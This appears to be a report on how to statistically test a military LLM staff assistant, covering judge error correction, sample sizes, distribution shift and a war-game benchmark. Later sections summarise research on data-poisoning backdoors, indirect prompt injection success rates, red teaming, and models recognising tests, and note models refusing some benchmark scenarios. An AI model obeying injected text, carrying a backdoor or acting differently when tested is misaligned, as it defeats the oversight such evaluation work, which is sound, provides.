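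A model judge can look better than it is if testers compare it with an average of experts. In the management study, the judge agreed with the experts' average more closely than the experts agreed with one another. But averaging 16 people cancels out much of their individual inconsistency, which makes the average easier to agree with than any one of them. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues made a fairer comparison by leaving out one planner at a time and using the majority view of the other three. The omitted planner agreed with that majority at a kappa of 0.52 on average, and the judge at 0.46. The judge was therefore slightly worse than another planner, though it cost far less.

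### Correcting the judge's score

Even a decent judge can give a badly wrong pass rate. A judge's sensitivity is the share of acceptable drafts it passes, and its specificity is the share of faulty drafts it fails. Suppose the staff assistant's judge has a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.50, so it rarely fails an acceptable draft but passes half of the faulty ones. Suppose also that it passes 80 percent of all the assistant's drafts.

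The drafts it passes are a mixture of good ones that it recognised and bad ones that it missed:

$$\text{observed rate} = \text{true rate} \times \text{sensitivity} + (1 - \text{true rate}) \times (1 - \text{specificity})$$

Solving for the true rate gives a correction that epidemiologists have used since 1978 for imperfect medical tests. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend it for model judges:

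$$\text{true pass rate} = \frac{\text{observed rate} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

For the staff assistant, this is (0.80 + 0.50 − 1)/(0.95 + 0.50 − 1) = 0.30/0.45, or about 67 percent. If 200 of 300 drafts are acceptable, the judge passes 190 of them and 50 of the 100 faulty ones. That is 240 of 300, or 80 percent, matching the uncorrected score. One draft in three is therefore faulty, rather than the one in five that the uncorrected score suggests.

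To estimate the judge's error rates, the agency has a jury score a random sample of the drafts the judge has scored. Suppose the jury scores 300 drafts and finds 200 acceptable and 100 faulty. If the judge passed 190 of the acceptable drafts and failed 50 of the faulty ones, its estimated accuracy is 0.95 on acceptable drafts and 0.50 on faulty ones.

They are only estimates, and the correction more than doubles any error in the numerator because it divides by 0.45. If the judge marks 3,000 further drafts, the uncorrected score has a 95 percent margin of error of about 1.4 points either way, but that margin is centered on the wrong number. Lee and colleagues' variance formula gives the corrected 67 percent a margin of about 9 points. Having the judge mark a million drafts would reduce this only to about 8.5, since most of the uncertainty comes from the jury's 300 drafts.

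The jury's result alone, without a judge, has a narrower margin. The jury passed 200 of 300 randomly chosen drafts, which is 67 percent with a margin of about 5 points. Lee and colleagues worked out when the corrected judge does better than the jury alone. A judge that is equally accurate on good and bad drafts must be right at least 85 percent of the time in the most favourable case, when half of the drafts are acceptable, and about 93 percent of the time when nine in ten are. None of the seven judges they tested on people's votes between rival chatbots met the condition, although one judge did on an easier benchmark.

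Measuring a judge's error rates once and reusing them for every later version of the assistant can give badly wrong results. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a test on exam questions in which judges were much better at telling right answers from wrong ones for one model than for another. Reusing error rates across models led to a confident finding that the better model was the worse one.

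The same could happen to the brigade. Suppose a new version of the assistant writes acceptable drafts 65 percent of the time, down from 67 percent, but its faulty drafts are more fluent, so the judge catches only 40 percent of them. The judge passes about 83 percent of the new drafts. Correcting that figure with the judge's old error rates gives 73 percent. The agency would report a six-point improvement when the assistant had become two points worse.

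To avoid this, the jury has to score some drafts from each new version. Fiedler got steadier results from PPI++, a method that requires such a sample. It starts with the jury's pass rate, then adjusts it according to whether the judge scored the larger set of drafts higher or lower than the jury's sample. For the staff assistant, this would narrow the jury's margin from 5.3 points to about 4.6. The improvement is modest, but the judge can also search the larger set for suspicious drafts that the jury should read.

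Both methods treat the jury's verdict as correct. If the jurors agree no better than the MA-Bench planners did, a different panel of equally good officers might have passed 60 or 75 percent of the drafts, and no calculation based on one panel's verdicts would reveal that difference. The agency could check by giving some of the drafts to a second panel.

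## How many test cases are enough?

A jury can estimate the staff assistant's pass rate to within about 5 points by reading 300 of its drafts. That may be enough to choose between two products, but it is too few to show whether the assistant leaves out a casualty report once in a thousand drafts. The average could also be good even if the assistant writes poor drafts whenever the brigade's orders conflict. The agency therefore has to decide which conditions to test as well as how many drafts to score.

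### Choosing the conditions

Weapon testers plan their trials with a method called design of experiments. They list the factors that might affect performance, such as terrain, and choose a few levels for each, such as desert and mountain. Then they pick combinations that will show which factors matter. In DOT&E's *Guidance on the use of Design of Experiments (DOE) in Operational Test* (2010), the test director asked the services for plans built this way that included statistical measures to help officials decide "how much testing is enough?" According to a later DOT&E memorandum (2013), testing is partly meant to check whether a system meets a requirement, but the larger goal is to learn how the factors change performance.

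DOT&E's *Design of Experiments* describes a plan for testing a guided weapon against fixed targets. The planners chose two levels each for the sun's elevation and the target's orientation and contrast, and four for terrain, for a total of 2 × 2 × 2 × 4 = 32 combinations. Aircraft would fly each combination three times with the weapon still attached, for 96 runs, because another pass cost much less than another flight. The planners accepted a 20 percent risk of concluding that a factor mattered when it didn't (80 percent confidence). In return, they had a better than 95 percent chance (the test's power) of detecting a factor that shifted the seeker's aim by one standard deviation.

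Testers would learn much less from 96 runs of the staff assistant, because a pass or a fail carries less information than an error in metres. When about 85 percent of drafts pass, the standard deviation is 36 percentage points. Suppose testers score 48 drafts written with current orders in the document store and 48 written with an obsolete order left in. If the obsolete order cuts the pass rate from 90 to 80 percent, they have only about a 54 percent chance of detecting the drop at the same confidence level.

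For language-model systems, O'Brien sorts the factors into five categories and warns that even a simple system has far more of them than anyone can test. The agency might begin with one from each:

| Category | Factor for the staff assistant | Levels |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Officer's experience | Novice, mid-career, advanced |
| Tasks | Time to produce the summary | Short, typical, long |
| Documents | Orders in the document store | Current only, one obsolete, two contradictory |
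| System | Configuration | One, fixed for the whole test |
| Answers | Where a fact the commander needs appears | One report, several reports, no report |

O'Brien's longer lists include jargon, typing errors and scanned pages that software reads badly. For some of these, O'Brien recommends pairs of test items that differ in one respect, such as the same report with and without a misspelt village name. If the assistant gets only the correctly spelt version right, the misspelling is the likely cause, though testers would want to see the same result more than once.

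### Pairwise coverage

With the configuration fixed, the table leaves four factors at three levels each, or 81 combinations. Pairwise testing covers every pair of levels at least once, and here nine cases are enough:

| Case | Officer | Time | Orders | Fact appears in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Novice | Short | Current | One report |
| 2 | Novice | Typical | Obsolete | Several reports |
| 3 | Novice | Long | Contradictory | No report |
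| 4 | Mid-career | Short | Obsolete | No report |
| 5 | Mid-career | Typical | Contradictory | One report |
| 6 | Mid-career | Long | Current | Several reports |
| 7 | Advanced | Short | Contradictory | Several reports |
| 8 | Advanced | Typical | Current | No report |
| 9 | Advanced | Long | Obsolete | One report |

The saving in tests grows quickly with the number of factors. According to *Combinatorial Testing*, 20 factors with five levels each have about 95 trillion combinations, but as few as 45 tests can cover every pair.

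The evidence for focusing on small combinations comes from ordinary software. LogiGear Magazine's *Combinatorial Software Testing* reports that a single value caused about 40 percent of one web server's failures, and the interaction of two parameters caused another 30 percent. Combinations of three or fewer accounted for almost 90 percent. Pairwise tests would therefore miss many failures, which is why Kuhn, Lei and Kacker, in *Practical Combinatorial Testing*, recommend going beyond pairs. The nine cases above don't include a novice with too little time and contradictory orders, a combination an experienced tester would probably try first. Covering every three-way combination would take 27 cases.

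Language models may not fail in the same pattern as a web server. *M$^3$-Test* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about images, judged a reduced set of tests by the failures it exposed, because earlier work had found that wider coverage does not always find more defects. A conventional program also tends to fail every time it meets a combination that triggers a fault, while a language model may fail only sometimes. If the staff assistant gets one in five drafts wrong under some combination, a single case has an 80 percent chance of missing the problem. Testing ten different batches under each of the nine sets of conditions would cut that chance to 11 percent, but would require 90 drafts.

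### Trials without a failure

For the most serious errors, the Army will want an upper limit on how often they happen. Reliability engineers often set one by requiring a run of trials with no failures. If a system handles a share $R$ of cases correctly, it will get through $n$ independent trials with probability $R^n$. Testers choose $n$ so that a system no better than $R$ would have at most a $1 - C$ chance of doing so, where $C$ is the confidence they want:

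$$n = \frac{\ln(1 - C)}{\ln(R)}$$

ReliaWiki's *Non-Parametric Binomial Test Design Example* applies this to a reliability of 80 percent at 90 percent confidence, which requires 11 trials. Higher standards require many more. The table assumes the same confidence level, ten summaries a day and ten minutes for an officer to check each draft against the reports.

| Reliability to show | Faultless trials | Failures in service at that reliability | Officer time to score the trials |
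|---|---|---|---|
| 95 percent | 45 | One every 2 days | 7.5 hours |
| 99 percent | 230 | One every 10 days | 38 hours |
| 99.9 percent | 2,302 | One every 100 days | 384 hours |

Good systems often fail this test. An assistant that is right 98 percent of the time exceeds the 95 percent standard, yet it has only a 40 percent chance of completing 45 trials without a failure. The agency could allow one failure if it ran 77 trials. It has to choose the rule before testing starts, because a contractor who may start again after every failure will eventually get 45 successes in a row.

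Testers also have to define failure narrowly. If a jury fails drafts for poor organisation and the model's pass rate is 85 percent, the jury almost certainly won't see 45 good drafts in a row. The formula suits errors such as leaving out a casualty report or moving a friendly unit to the wrong side of a river.

The usual formula for error bars is also misleading when the assistant passes every case. It uses the observed pass rate, so 45 passes out of 45 give a margin of zero, as if the agency had proved the assistant perfect. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that the usual method is adequate for thousands of cases but understates the uncertainty in small, specialised evaluations, as military ones will often be.

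### Why a thousand prompts are not a thousand trials

All these calculations assume independent trials. O'Brien points out that earlier prompts can affect later ones if they remain in the model's context window, the text it considers when it writes. Testers can prevent this by starting a new session for each case. Similarity between prompts from the same source is harder to deal with.

Suppose the agency asks 30 watch officers for ten prompts each. If the assistant misreads one officer's shorthand in the first prompt, it will probably misread it in several others. Statisticians describe this with a correlation, $\rho$. At 0, two results from the same officer are no more alike than results from different officers, and at 1 the first result settles the other nine. With $m$ prompts from each officer, clustering multiplies the variance of the average score by the design effect:

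$$\text{design effect} = 1 + (m - 1)\rho$$

If $\rho$ is 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8, so the 300 prompts provide about as much information as 107 independent ones. The margin of error for a 90 percent pass rate is then 5.7 points instead of 3.4. If all 300 prompts passed, testers could claim roughly 98 percent reliability at 90 percent confidence, compared with 99.2 percent if the prompts were independent.

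Collecting more prompts from the same 30 officers would barely help. A hundred from each, or 3,000 in total, would be equivalent to 144 independent prompts, and no number from these officers could be equivalent to more than 150. Two prompts from each of 150 officers, or 300 in total, would be equivalent to 250.

The user trial has the same problem on a smaller scale. Its 24 officers each encountered two planted errors. At the same correlation, those 48 errors provide as much information as 40 independent ones, so a catch rate of 60 percent has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points. Comparing two such trials could reveal a fall in the catch rate from 60 percent to 20 percent, but could easily miss a fall to 50 percent.

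Clustering can greatly increase the uncertainty of evaluation scores. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recalculated the standard errors of Anthropic models' scores on reading tests that ask several questions about each passage. On one test, accounting for clustering tripled the standard error, so the test was about as informative as one with a ninth as many independent questions. On another, it raised the standard error by only 10 percent.

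*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) examines the effect of making new test cases by changing the names and numbers in old ones, a shortcut that might tempt military testers. When a model was tested on 100 maths problems from 100 different templates, its score varied between draws with a standard deviation of 2.65 points. When the 100 problems came from only ten templates, the standard deviation was 9.24 points, and the usual 95 percent interval contained the model's true score only 51 percent of the time. An agency that turned 30 batches of reports into 300 by swapping the village names could likewise overestimate the precision of its results.

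The correlation of 0.2 is an assumption, and the agency would have to measure the real one. Qiu found a correlation of about 0.74 for problems from the same template and about 0.04 for programming tasks from the same software project. With ten prompts per officer, 300 prompts would give as much information as 39 independent prompts at the higher correlation, or 225 at the lower. Thirty officers are also too few for a confident estimate. *GYROval* (2026) cites a common minimum of about 50 clusters, below which the usual correction tends to understate the uncertainty. The agency could borrow an estimate from earlier tests. For the programming tasks, Qiu used the results of ten earlier systems to predict how much clustering would widen the spread of a typical new system's score. The predictions were within 3 percent unless all the tasks came from one project.

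### Repeating a prompt and finding new ones

Running one batch of reports a thousand times measures how consistently the assistant handles that batch. Testers would learn that about 30 percent of its drafts describe the bridge as damaged or destroyed, but nothing about tomorrow night's reports. Miller separates the variance that comes from the choice of questions from the variance in the answers. With $n$ different prompts and $K$ runs of each, the variance of the average score is

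$$\frac{V_{\text{questions}} + V_{\text{answers}}/K}{n}$$

More repeats reduce only the second part. In Miller's example, the chance of a right answer is spread evenly from 0 to 100 percent across the questions. Running each prompt twice cuts the total variance by a third, and running it four times cuts the variance by half, but more runs can never cut it by more than two-thirds. Doubling the number of different prompts halves the variance and produces the same number of drafts to score as running each prompt twice.

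In AI 800-3, NIST, the American standards agency, makes a related distinction between accuracy on the questions in a test and accuracy on the wider set of similar questions. The Army needs the second figure, so its testers should spend most of their effort on new batches. Repeats are still useful for a few dangerous cases, where the testers want to know whether a correct draft was luck.

Miller advises against lowering the temperature just to get a steadier score. In one of Miller's examples, a model at a temperature of zero gets each question either always right or always wrong, which triples the variance between questions. Lowering the temperature in an operational test would also mean testing a configuration the brigade does not use.

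### Proposals for planning the tests

In *Test and Evaluation of Large Language Models to Support Informed Government Acquisition*, a Virginia Tech team (Chandrasekaran, Mayer, Frase and colleagues, 2025) proposes a framework for deciding what to test. The team considers three hypothetical purchases: a model built in-house, an existing model that a department fine-tunes, and a small drone with an unknown model inside. In the slides for the same work, Lanus, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2025) credit the test director's office as a funder.

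The fine-tuned model, which resembles the staff assistant, fills in forms from users' records. The department retrains it every six months without access to the base model's weights or training data. Chandrasekaran and colleagues would test three capabilities (understanding, reasoning and generation) and eleven qualities, including reliability, robustness and privacy. For reliability, testers would submit the same record several times and check whether the model extracts the same name each time. They would also try longer and shorter texts, and compare accuracy on old and new data sources after each retraining.

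The framework would help an agency notice, for example, that it had forgotten to test privacy, but it doesn't specify how many test cases are enough. Chandrasekaran and colleagues acknowledge that testers have no standard way to measure whether a set of tests is adequate. They observe that one example may be enough to reveal some faults, while unfair treatment of a group may show up only as a pattern across many examples. They also found far more research on testing models than on testing whole systems or monitoring them after deployment.

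An earlier proposal did include a sample-size formula. Cybenko, Ackerman and Lintilhac (2024), in *TEL'M*, set out five steps: choose the tasks, the properties of interest and the metrics, then design the experiments, and finally run and analyse them. To estimate a pass rate within a margin $\varepsilon$, with a chance $\alpha$ of being wrong, they require

$$N \geq \frac{\ln(2/\alpha)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

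For a margin of 5 points at 95 percent confidence, this formula gives 738 cases. A margin of 10 points needs 185, although a caption in *TEL'M* mistakenly gives 738 for that too. The formula is conservative because it makes no assumption about the true pass rate, and the usual approximation needs at most 385 cases for a 5-point margin. Both calculations assume that testers draw prompts independently from the ones users will send. Miller's method for clustered questions came out about seven months after *TEL'M*.

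Testers comparing two versions of a system need fewer cases if they give both the same prompts, since prompts that are hard for one version will usually be hard for the other. Small differences still take many cases to detect. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) reproduces Miller's calculation that about 969 shared questions give an 80 percent chance of detecting a 3-point difference. The number required quadruples when the difference halves, so detecting a 1.5-point difference would take about 3,900 questions.

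### Cheap drafts and expensive scores

Automated testing can produce thousands of drafts overnight, whereas a missile test uses up a missile. The batches of reports are harder to get. At ten a day, a two-week exercise produces 140, all from the same units and scenario. Collecting 2,302 would take more than seven months of exercises. Testers could have a language model write the batches, but Qiu's results suggest that thousands of variations on a few situations would be worth far less than thousands of independent cases.

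Scoring is expensive too. One officer would need nearly ten working weeks to check 2,302 drafts at ten minutes each, and a jury of three would need three times as many hours. A model judge is much cheaper, but its errors don't average out as independent errors would. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) found that the usual standard errors were 53 to 70 percent too small because they ignored how much the scores depended on the choice of judge and the wording of its instructions. The confidence intervals also contained the true value less often as the sample grew, because a larger sample narrowed them without correcting for the choices that every score shared.

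To certify that a failure rate is below a limit, *Noisy but Valid* (2026) combines a judge's scores with a small human-scored sample and makes the pass mark stricter to allow for uncertainty about the judge.

Software can check for some serious failures without a judge. If testers plant a report of three wounded soldiers in a batch, a program can search the draft for the number and the unit, and pass only the doubtful cases to an officer. Automated testing works best here because the agency can generate thousands of drafts and knows what each should contain. The agency still has to vary the reports enough that the results don't all come from one cluster.

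Testers can also look for rare failures in the conditions where those failures are most likely. Suppose the brigade's orders conflict in 2 percent of real batches, and the assistant then follows the wrong order one time in ten. A random sample would need about 5,000 batches to produce ten of these failures, but testers could expect ten from only 100 batches written to include conflicting orders. Multiplying the 10 percent failure rate by the 2 percent of batches with conflicts gives an overall rate for this failure of one in 500 batches, provided that orders conflict as often in the field as the testers assumed. The method doesn't help with a failure whose cause nobody has guessed. If such a failure occurs once in a thousand drafts, a random sample of 300 drafts has a 74 percent chance of containing none.

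Some failures matter even though they are too rare to test for in these ways. An error in one draft out of 10,000 would appear about once in three years in a single brigade, but about once a month if 30 brigades used the assistant. Ruling out a rate that high with 90 percent confidence would take 23,025 independent drafts without a failure. If software can't recognise the error, a jury would have to read all of those drafts, and no jury is going to do that. The Army would then be safer keeping an officer responsible for checking casualty figures and unit positions against the original reports.

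## What if the field, or an enemy, differs from the test?

All of these sample sizes are valid only if the test reports resemble the ones the assistant will receive in service. But armies test in exercises and then fight somewhere else, against enemies who try to confuse them. Weapon testers have always had this problem, and they have a good workaround for aircraft.

### Filling the gaps between test points

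Test pilots do not fly every combination of speed and altitude. If an aircraft handles well at 400 knots and at 450, engineers can usually assume that it will handle well at 425, because the forces on it change gradually over that range. They also know from physics where this assumption fails. The Department of Defense's guidebook on developmental testing of AI gives the example of Mach 1, the speed of sound, near which an aircraft's performance can change abruptly. It also gives an example from human factors research, where two-way voice conversation gets sharply worse as the delay approaches 200 milliseconds. Testers who know where such an abrupt change occurs can add test points around it.

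For most machine learning, according to the guidebook, no physical or empirical theory predicts where performance will change sharply, as an aircraft's does near Mach 1. A small change in the input can cause a large change in the output, and the inputs that cause trouble may be scattered among ordinary ones instead of lying at the edges. Designed experiments depend on interpolation. Testers assume that performance changes continuously between the conditions they tried, and that the spread of results at those conditions limits the error in between. The guidebook concludes that these designs tend to make a model look more predictable than it is and to miss its worst behaviour. It still recommends them for measuring average performance, alongside testers who search for failures between the planned points.

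The developmental test office takes the same view on the Department of Defense's web page about AI testing, and concludes that testing has to continue after fielding. Jordan and Sparrow (2025), in *Early and Developmental Test and Evaluation of AI-Enabled Systems*, presented the guidebook to practitioners and planned a second edition that would cover generative AI. One certification challenge they raised was whether testers can describe a model's worst-case performance and its sensitivity to small changes well enough to support an approval.

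Interpolation is even harder with text, because reports have no natural order. If the staff assistant correctly summarises "three wounded at the checkpoint" and "five wounded at the checkpoint", testers can reasonably expect it to cope with four. They know much less about how it would handle "3 wounded, 1 poss same as earlier", which does not lie between the other two on any scale.

A model that handles fifty village names will almost certainly handle the fifty-first, and testers can rely on that kind of experience without a theory to explain it. They can use it to estimate the model's average performance, but not to guarantee how the model will handle a particular message.

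### Changes in the mix, the inputs and the right answer

Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs a model was trained or tested on and those it meets in use. For the brigade, it helps to separate three kinds of change:

| What changes | Example | What testers can do |
|---|---|---|
| The mix of tasks | Fighting starts, and more of the reports are confused | Reweight the existing results |
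| The inputs themselves | An allied battalion joins and sends machine-translated reports | Collect such reports and test them |
| What counts as correct | A new order makes drone sightings the commander's first priority | Rewrite the scoring guide and score again |

*DriftGuard* (2026), a study of software that moderates toxic comments, uses statistical terms for such changes. Covariate shift is a change in the inputs, and concept drift is a change in the relation between an input and its correct answer. Label shift is a change in how common each answer is, and it matters more for a model that sorts reports into categories than for one that writes summaries.

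A change in the mix is the easiest to deal with. Suppose the assistant writes an acceptable draft for 95 percent of routine batches and 60 percent of confused ones. If the agency's test contained 80 percent routine batches and 20 percent confused ones, the overall score would be

$$0.80 \times 95 + 0.20 \times 60 = 88 \text{ percent}$$

In the field, 40 percent of the batches are routine and 60 percent are confused:

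$$0.40 \times 95 + 0.60 \times 60 = 74 \text{ percent}$$

The assistant has not changed and performs as well as before on each kind of batch, but a commander who was told to expect 88 percent would see 26 faulty drafts in every 100 instead of 12. The agency can avoid this surprise by publishing a separate score for each kind of batch, so that any brigade can work out the figure for its own mix.

The sample should also allow for a different mix. If the agency scored 300 drafts in the 80/20 proportion, only 60 would come from confused batches. The margin of error would be about 3.3 points for the 88 percent figure, but 7.5 points for the 74 percent figure. Scoring 150 drafts of each kind would reduce the second margin to 4.9 points and leave the first almost unchanged.

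Reweighting cannot account for a kind of input that nobody tested. Suppose the field's batches are 30 percent routine, 50 percent confused, and 20 percent translated reports from the allied battalion, which were not tested. The routine and confused batches contribute 28.5 and 30 points to the overall score. The total could then be anywhere from 58.5 percent, if the assistant fails on every translated batch, to 78.5 percent, if it fails on none. The test results cannot narrow that range. The Department of Defense's guidebook on autonomous systems warns that AI components whose workings testers cannot inspect have unknown performance in untested scenarios.

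The calculation also assumes that confused batches in the field are no worse than those in the test. Officers writing test material in an office may think of a few contradictions and some bad spelling, but not of three units using the same call sign while someone jams the radio.

### Measuring the distance from test to field

For the systems it covers, the Department of Defense's AI test manual suggests comparing how much the test data differ from the training data and how closely they match the operational environment. Testers can easily compare temperatures or ranges, but to compare two sets of reports, they first have to turn the text into numbers.

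*Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) describes two ways to do this. Software can convert each text into a list of numbers, as the staff assistant's retrieval software does, and then compare the lists for the field reports with those for the test reports. For example, it could find the closest test report to each field report and average the distances. Alternatively, a reference language model can calculate how probable each text is. If the field reports are much less probable than the test reports, they are unfamiliar in some way. The study applied four such measures to 192 pairs of familiar and unfamiliar settings.

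These measures can easily mislead the brigade. "Bridge intact" and "bridge not intact" might lie very close together, although the difference could decide where the commander sends a battalion. A new message template could move every report far from the test set without making any of them harder to summarise. As *DriftGuard* points out, inputs can drift without any loss of performance, so operators should also monitor what the model does. Conversely, when a new order changes the commander's priorities, the old style of summary becomes wrong even though the incoming reports look the same.

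A model's confidence is also an unreliable guide. *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection* (2026) tested detectors, programs that judge whether a person or a machine wrote a text. The detectors did worse on unfamiliar material than their scores on familiar material suggested, and training on more sources did not solve the problem. On ten subject areas withheld from training, one detector was at least 95 percent sure of its answer for 99.4 percent of the texts.

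### Drift alarms

A drift alarm warns operators when recent data no longer resemble the test data. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) treats this as change-point detection, a problem that factory engineers have worked on since the 1950s. The designer has to trade false alarms against delay in detecting a change. According to the paper, the change may lie in the prompts, the model, the retrieval system, the tools or the refusal rules, so an alarm gives the brigade a reason to investigate but does not identify the cause.

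Suppose an officer audits 20 randomly chosen drafts a week. In normal times 12 percent are faulty, and when the fighting starts the figure rises to 26 percent, as in the example above. The brigade has to choose how many faulty drafts in a week will set off the alarm:

| Alarm threshold | Average time between false alarms | Average time to detect the real change | Faulty drafts written by then |
|---|---|---|---|
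| 5 of 20 | 12 weeks | 1.6 weeks | 29 |
| 6 of 20 | 38 weeks | 2.4 weeks | 43 |
| 7 of 20 | Nearly 3 years | 4 weeks | 74 |

The last column assumes ten drafts a day. None of these settings is much use in a four-day battle. Auditing more drafts would shorten the delay, but the brigade will have few officers to spare once the fighting starts.

A second language model could do some of the auditing. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) combined a few human labels with many labels from a model to monitor a small question-answering system. When the researchers started giving the system questions it could not answer, the combined method raised the alarm significantly sooner. The benefit depended on the labelling model's accuracy, which could be lower in the brigade's case because that model would also be reading unfamiliar reports.

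Software can apply measures of distance to every report within seconds, without an officer. A brigade should use them as an early warning and send the strangest batches to the auditor. According to the Department of Defense's AI guidebook, drift detection may depend on recording inputs and outputs that no single mission requires. The Army would therefore have to ask the contractor for those records before buying the assistant.

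### WARBENCH

The best public evidence on how military performance changes when information gets worse comes from *WARBENCH*, published in March 2026. Its 136 scenarios describe real conflicts since 1945, with the names of countries, places and weapons removed. Nine models acted as tactical commanders and proposed a course of action. Two scores cover the law of war and a third measures speed. The relevant score here is decision quality, which is marked out of ten and then rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Choosing targets and allocating forces are worth three points each, and timing and protecting one's own troops are worth two each.

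The researchers then degraded the scenarios in two ways. They deleted 20, 40, 60 or 80 percent of the tactical information, or replaced the same shares of it with conflicting reports from sources that seemed credible. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score of the nine models with full information:

| Information given to Claude Opus 4.6 | Decision quality |
|---|---|
| Complete | 0.84 |
| 20 percent missing | 0.82 |
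| 40 percent missing | 0.74 |
| 60 percent missing | 0.52 |
| 40 percent contradictory | 0.48 |

A tester who stopped at 40 percent missing and extended the last drop in a straight line would have predicted a score of 0.66 at 60 percent, well above the real one. Contradictions lowered the score far more than gaps of the same size, so results from incomplete reports would have been a poor guide to results from conflicting ones.

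When the models lacked context, they tended to rely on whatever simple figures remained. For example, if a scenario gave troop numbers but not the terrain or the presence of civilians, they often just compared the numbers. When reports conflicted, they tended to pick one and ignore the rest. If the staff assistant did this, it would write a confident draft about the bridge without mentioning that the reports disagreed.

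Reweighting the test results can account for differences in terrain. Claude scored 0.94 in open country and 0.80 in cities, so an army expecting to fight only in cities should use the lower figure instead of the average. Refusals would be harder to foresee. The three commercial models all refused scenarios linked to the Arab-Israeli conflict, but no model refused any from the former Soviet Union. The scenarios were supposed to be anonymous, so the models presumably responded to some remaining clue in the text. A brigade that tested its assistant on a European exercise could find that the assistant refuses tasks after a move to the Middle East.

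The fall in scores overstates how badly the models performed. The marking scheme gives full marks only for identifying all the priority targets, which may be impossible once 60 percent of the information is gone. Human officers would do worse too, but nobody tested them on the same degraded scenarios. The three language models that did the marking were also among the nine tested. The researchers ran the tests in January and February 2026, and newer models may do better. The design is still worth copying. The test agency could remove or contradict a fifth of the facts in a batch, then two fifths, and see at what point officers working with the assistant start to do worse than officers working alone.

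### Attacks on the training data

An enemy can also make the field differ from the test. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.99* (2024) covers survivability and, unlike the AI test manual, does not exclude generative AI. It requires testers to find out whether a system and its users can prevent an attack, mitigate its effects and recover from it. Testers use cooperative tests, such as looking for weaknesses with the developer's help, and adversarial tests, in which they act as the enemy. The threats include AI-based ones, and programmes must plan to repeat the evaluation as threats change.

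Data poisoning means tampering with the data that developers use to train or test a model. It can create a backdoor, which makes the model misbehave only when it meets a particular trigger. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) found that about 250 malicious documents were enough to backdoor models of between 600 million and 13 billion weights, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The same pattern held for fine-tuning. Experts had previously assumed that an attacker would have to control a fixed share of the training data, which would be impractical for a very large model.

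This does not show that 250 documents could turn a leading model into a spy. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that the backdoor only made the models produce gibberish, and that the largest was much smaller than today's leading models. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) found that sensitivity to poisoned data also depends on how far training has progressed, so a single number is unlikely to apply in every case.

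Operational testers are badly placed to find a backdoor, because the assistant will behave normally however many batches they run if none contains the trigger. They can do more by checking where the data came from. People can read the contractor's few thousand fine-tuning pairs. At five minutes each, 3,000 pairs would take 250 hours, which is a lot of work but not absurd for a system that commanders will rely on. Nobody can read the base model's training text, so the Army depends on the vendor's precautions for that data.

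### Hostile text and red teams

An enemy may find it easier to attack the documents that the assistant reads. Enemies have long used false reports, which can fool an officer as well as a model. Language models are also vulnerable to indirect prompt injection, in which a document contains text that the model treats as an instruction. An officer reading the same document would probably notice something wrong, but the officer may read only the assistant's draft.

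Two large competitions give an idea of the risk. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes one in which almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to make 22 models break their rules. More than 62,000 attempts worked. Attacks hidden in outside material succeeded 27.1 percent of the time on average, compared with 5.7 percent for direct requests. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on another, in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models. All the models were vulnerable, with success rates from 0.5 to 8.5 percent.

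The competitions used different tasks, so the lower rates in the second do not prove that models became safer. Even at a 0.5 percent success rate, an enemy who got 200 hostile messages into the brigade's traffic would have a 63 percent chance that at least one worked, if attempts were independent. Real attempts are not independent. Contestants could usually see what happened and adjust, whereas an enemy outside the headquarters might not learn whether a message had any effect, though an enemy who did find one that worked could use it every night.

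The document store needs particular protection. The survey *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) cites an experiment in which adding five malicious documents for each targeted question produced the attacker's chosen result more than 90 percent of the time. The brigade's clerks control what goes into the store, so their procedures are part of the assistant's defences and should be tested too.

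Armed forces already use red teams, which are groups of people who play the enemy. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) traces them back to Prussian war games in the early nineteenth century and describes the formal units the Pentagon set up after the September 2001 attacks. For the staff assistant, a red team might get two weeks and only the access a capable enemy could obtain. Its members would use each result to choose their next attempt, which makes them far better at finding weaknesses than a fixed list of cases.

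A red team's success rate is therefore also a poor guide to how often the assistant will fail in service. The agency should report how much effort the first success took, what damage it did, whether the watch officers noticed, and how long they needed to remove the hostile text and correct the affected summaries. If the team finds nothing, the agency should report how long the team tried, because a better-funded enemy may try for longer.

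### Models that recognise a test

Unlike aircraft, some language models can distinguish a test from ordinary use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models 746 records, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use, and asked which were which. Each model's score was how often it would rate a randomly chosen evaluation as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation, so guessing would score 50 percent. The models scored from 76 to 89 percent, and for each of the three commercial developers, the newest model scored higher than the older ones.

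These models were answering a direct question, and they might not think about it otherwise. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) examined the internal activity of six models with downloadable weights and found a signal in each that separated test prompts from real ones, but at least 93.9 percent of each model's answers gave no sign of it. So if a model never mentions being tested, testers cannot conclude that it has failed to recognise the test. In the two models whose training stages the researchers could compare, supervised fine-tuning strengthened the signal. That fine-tuning was general training for conversation, so the effect of a contractor's military fine-tuning is unknown.

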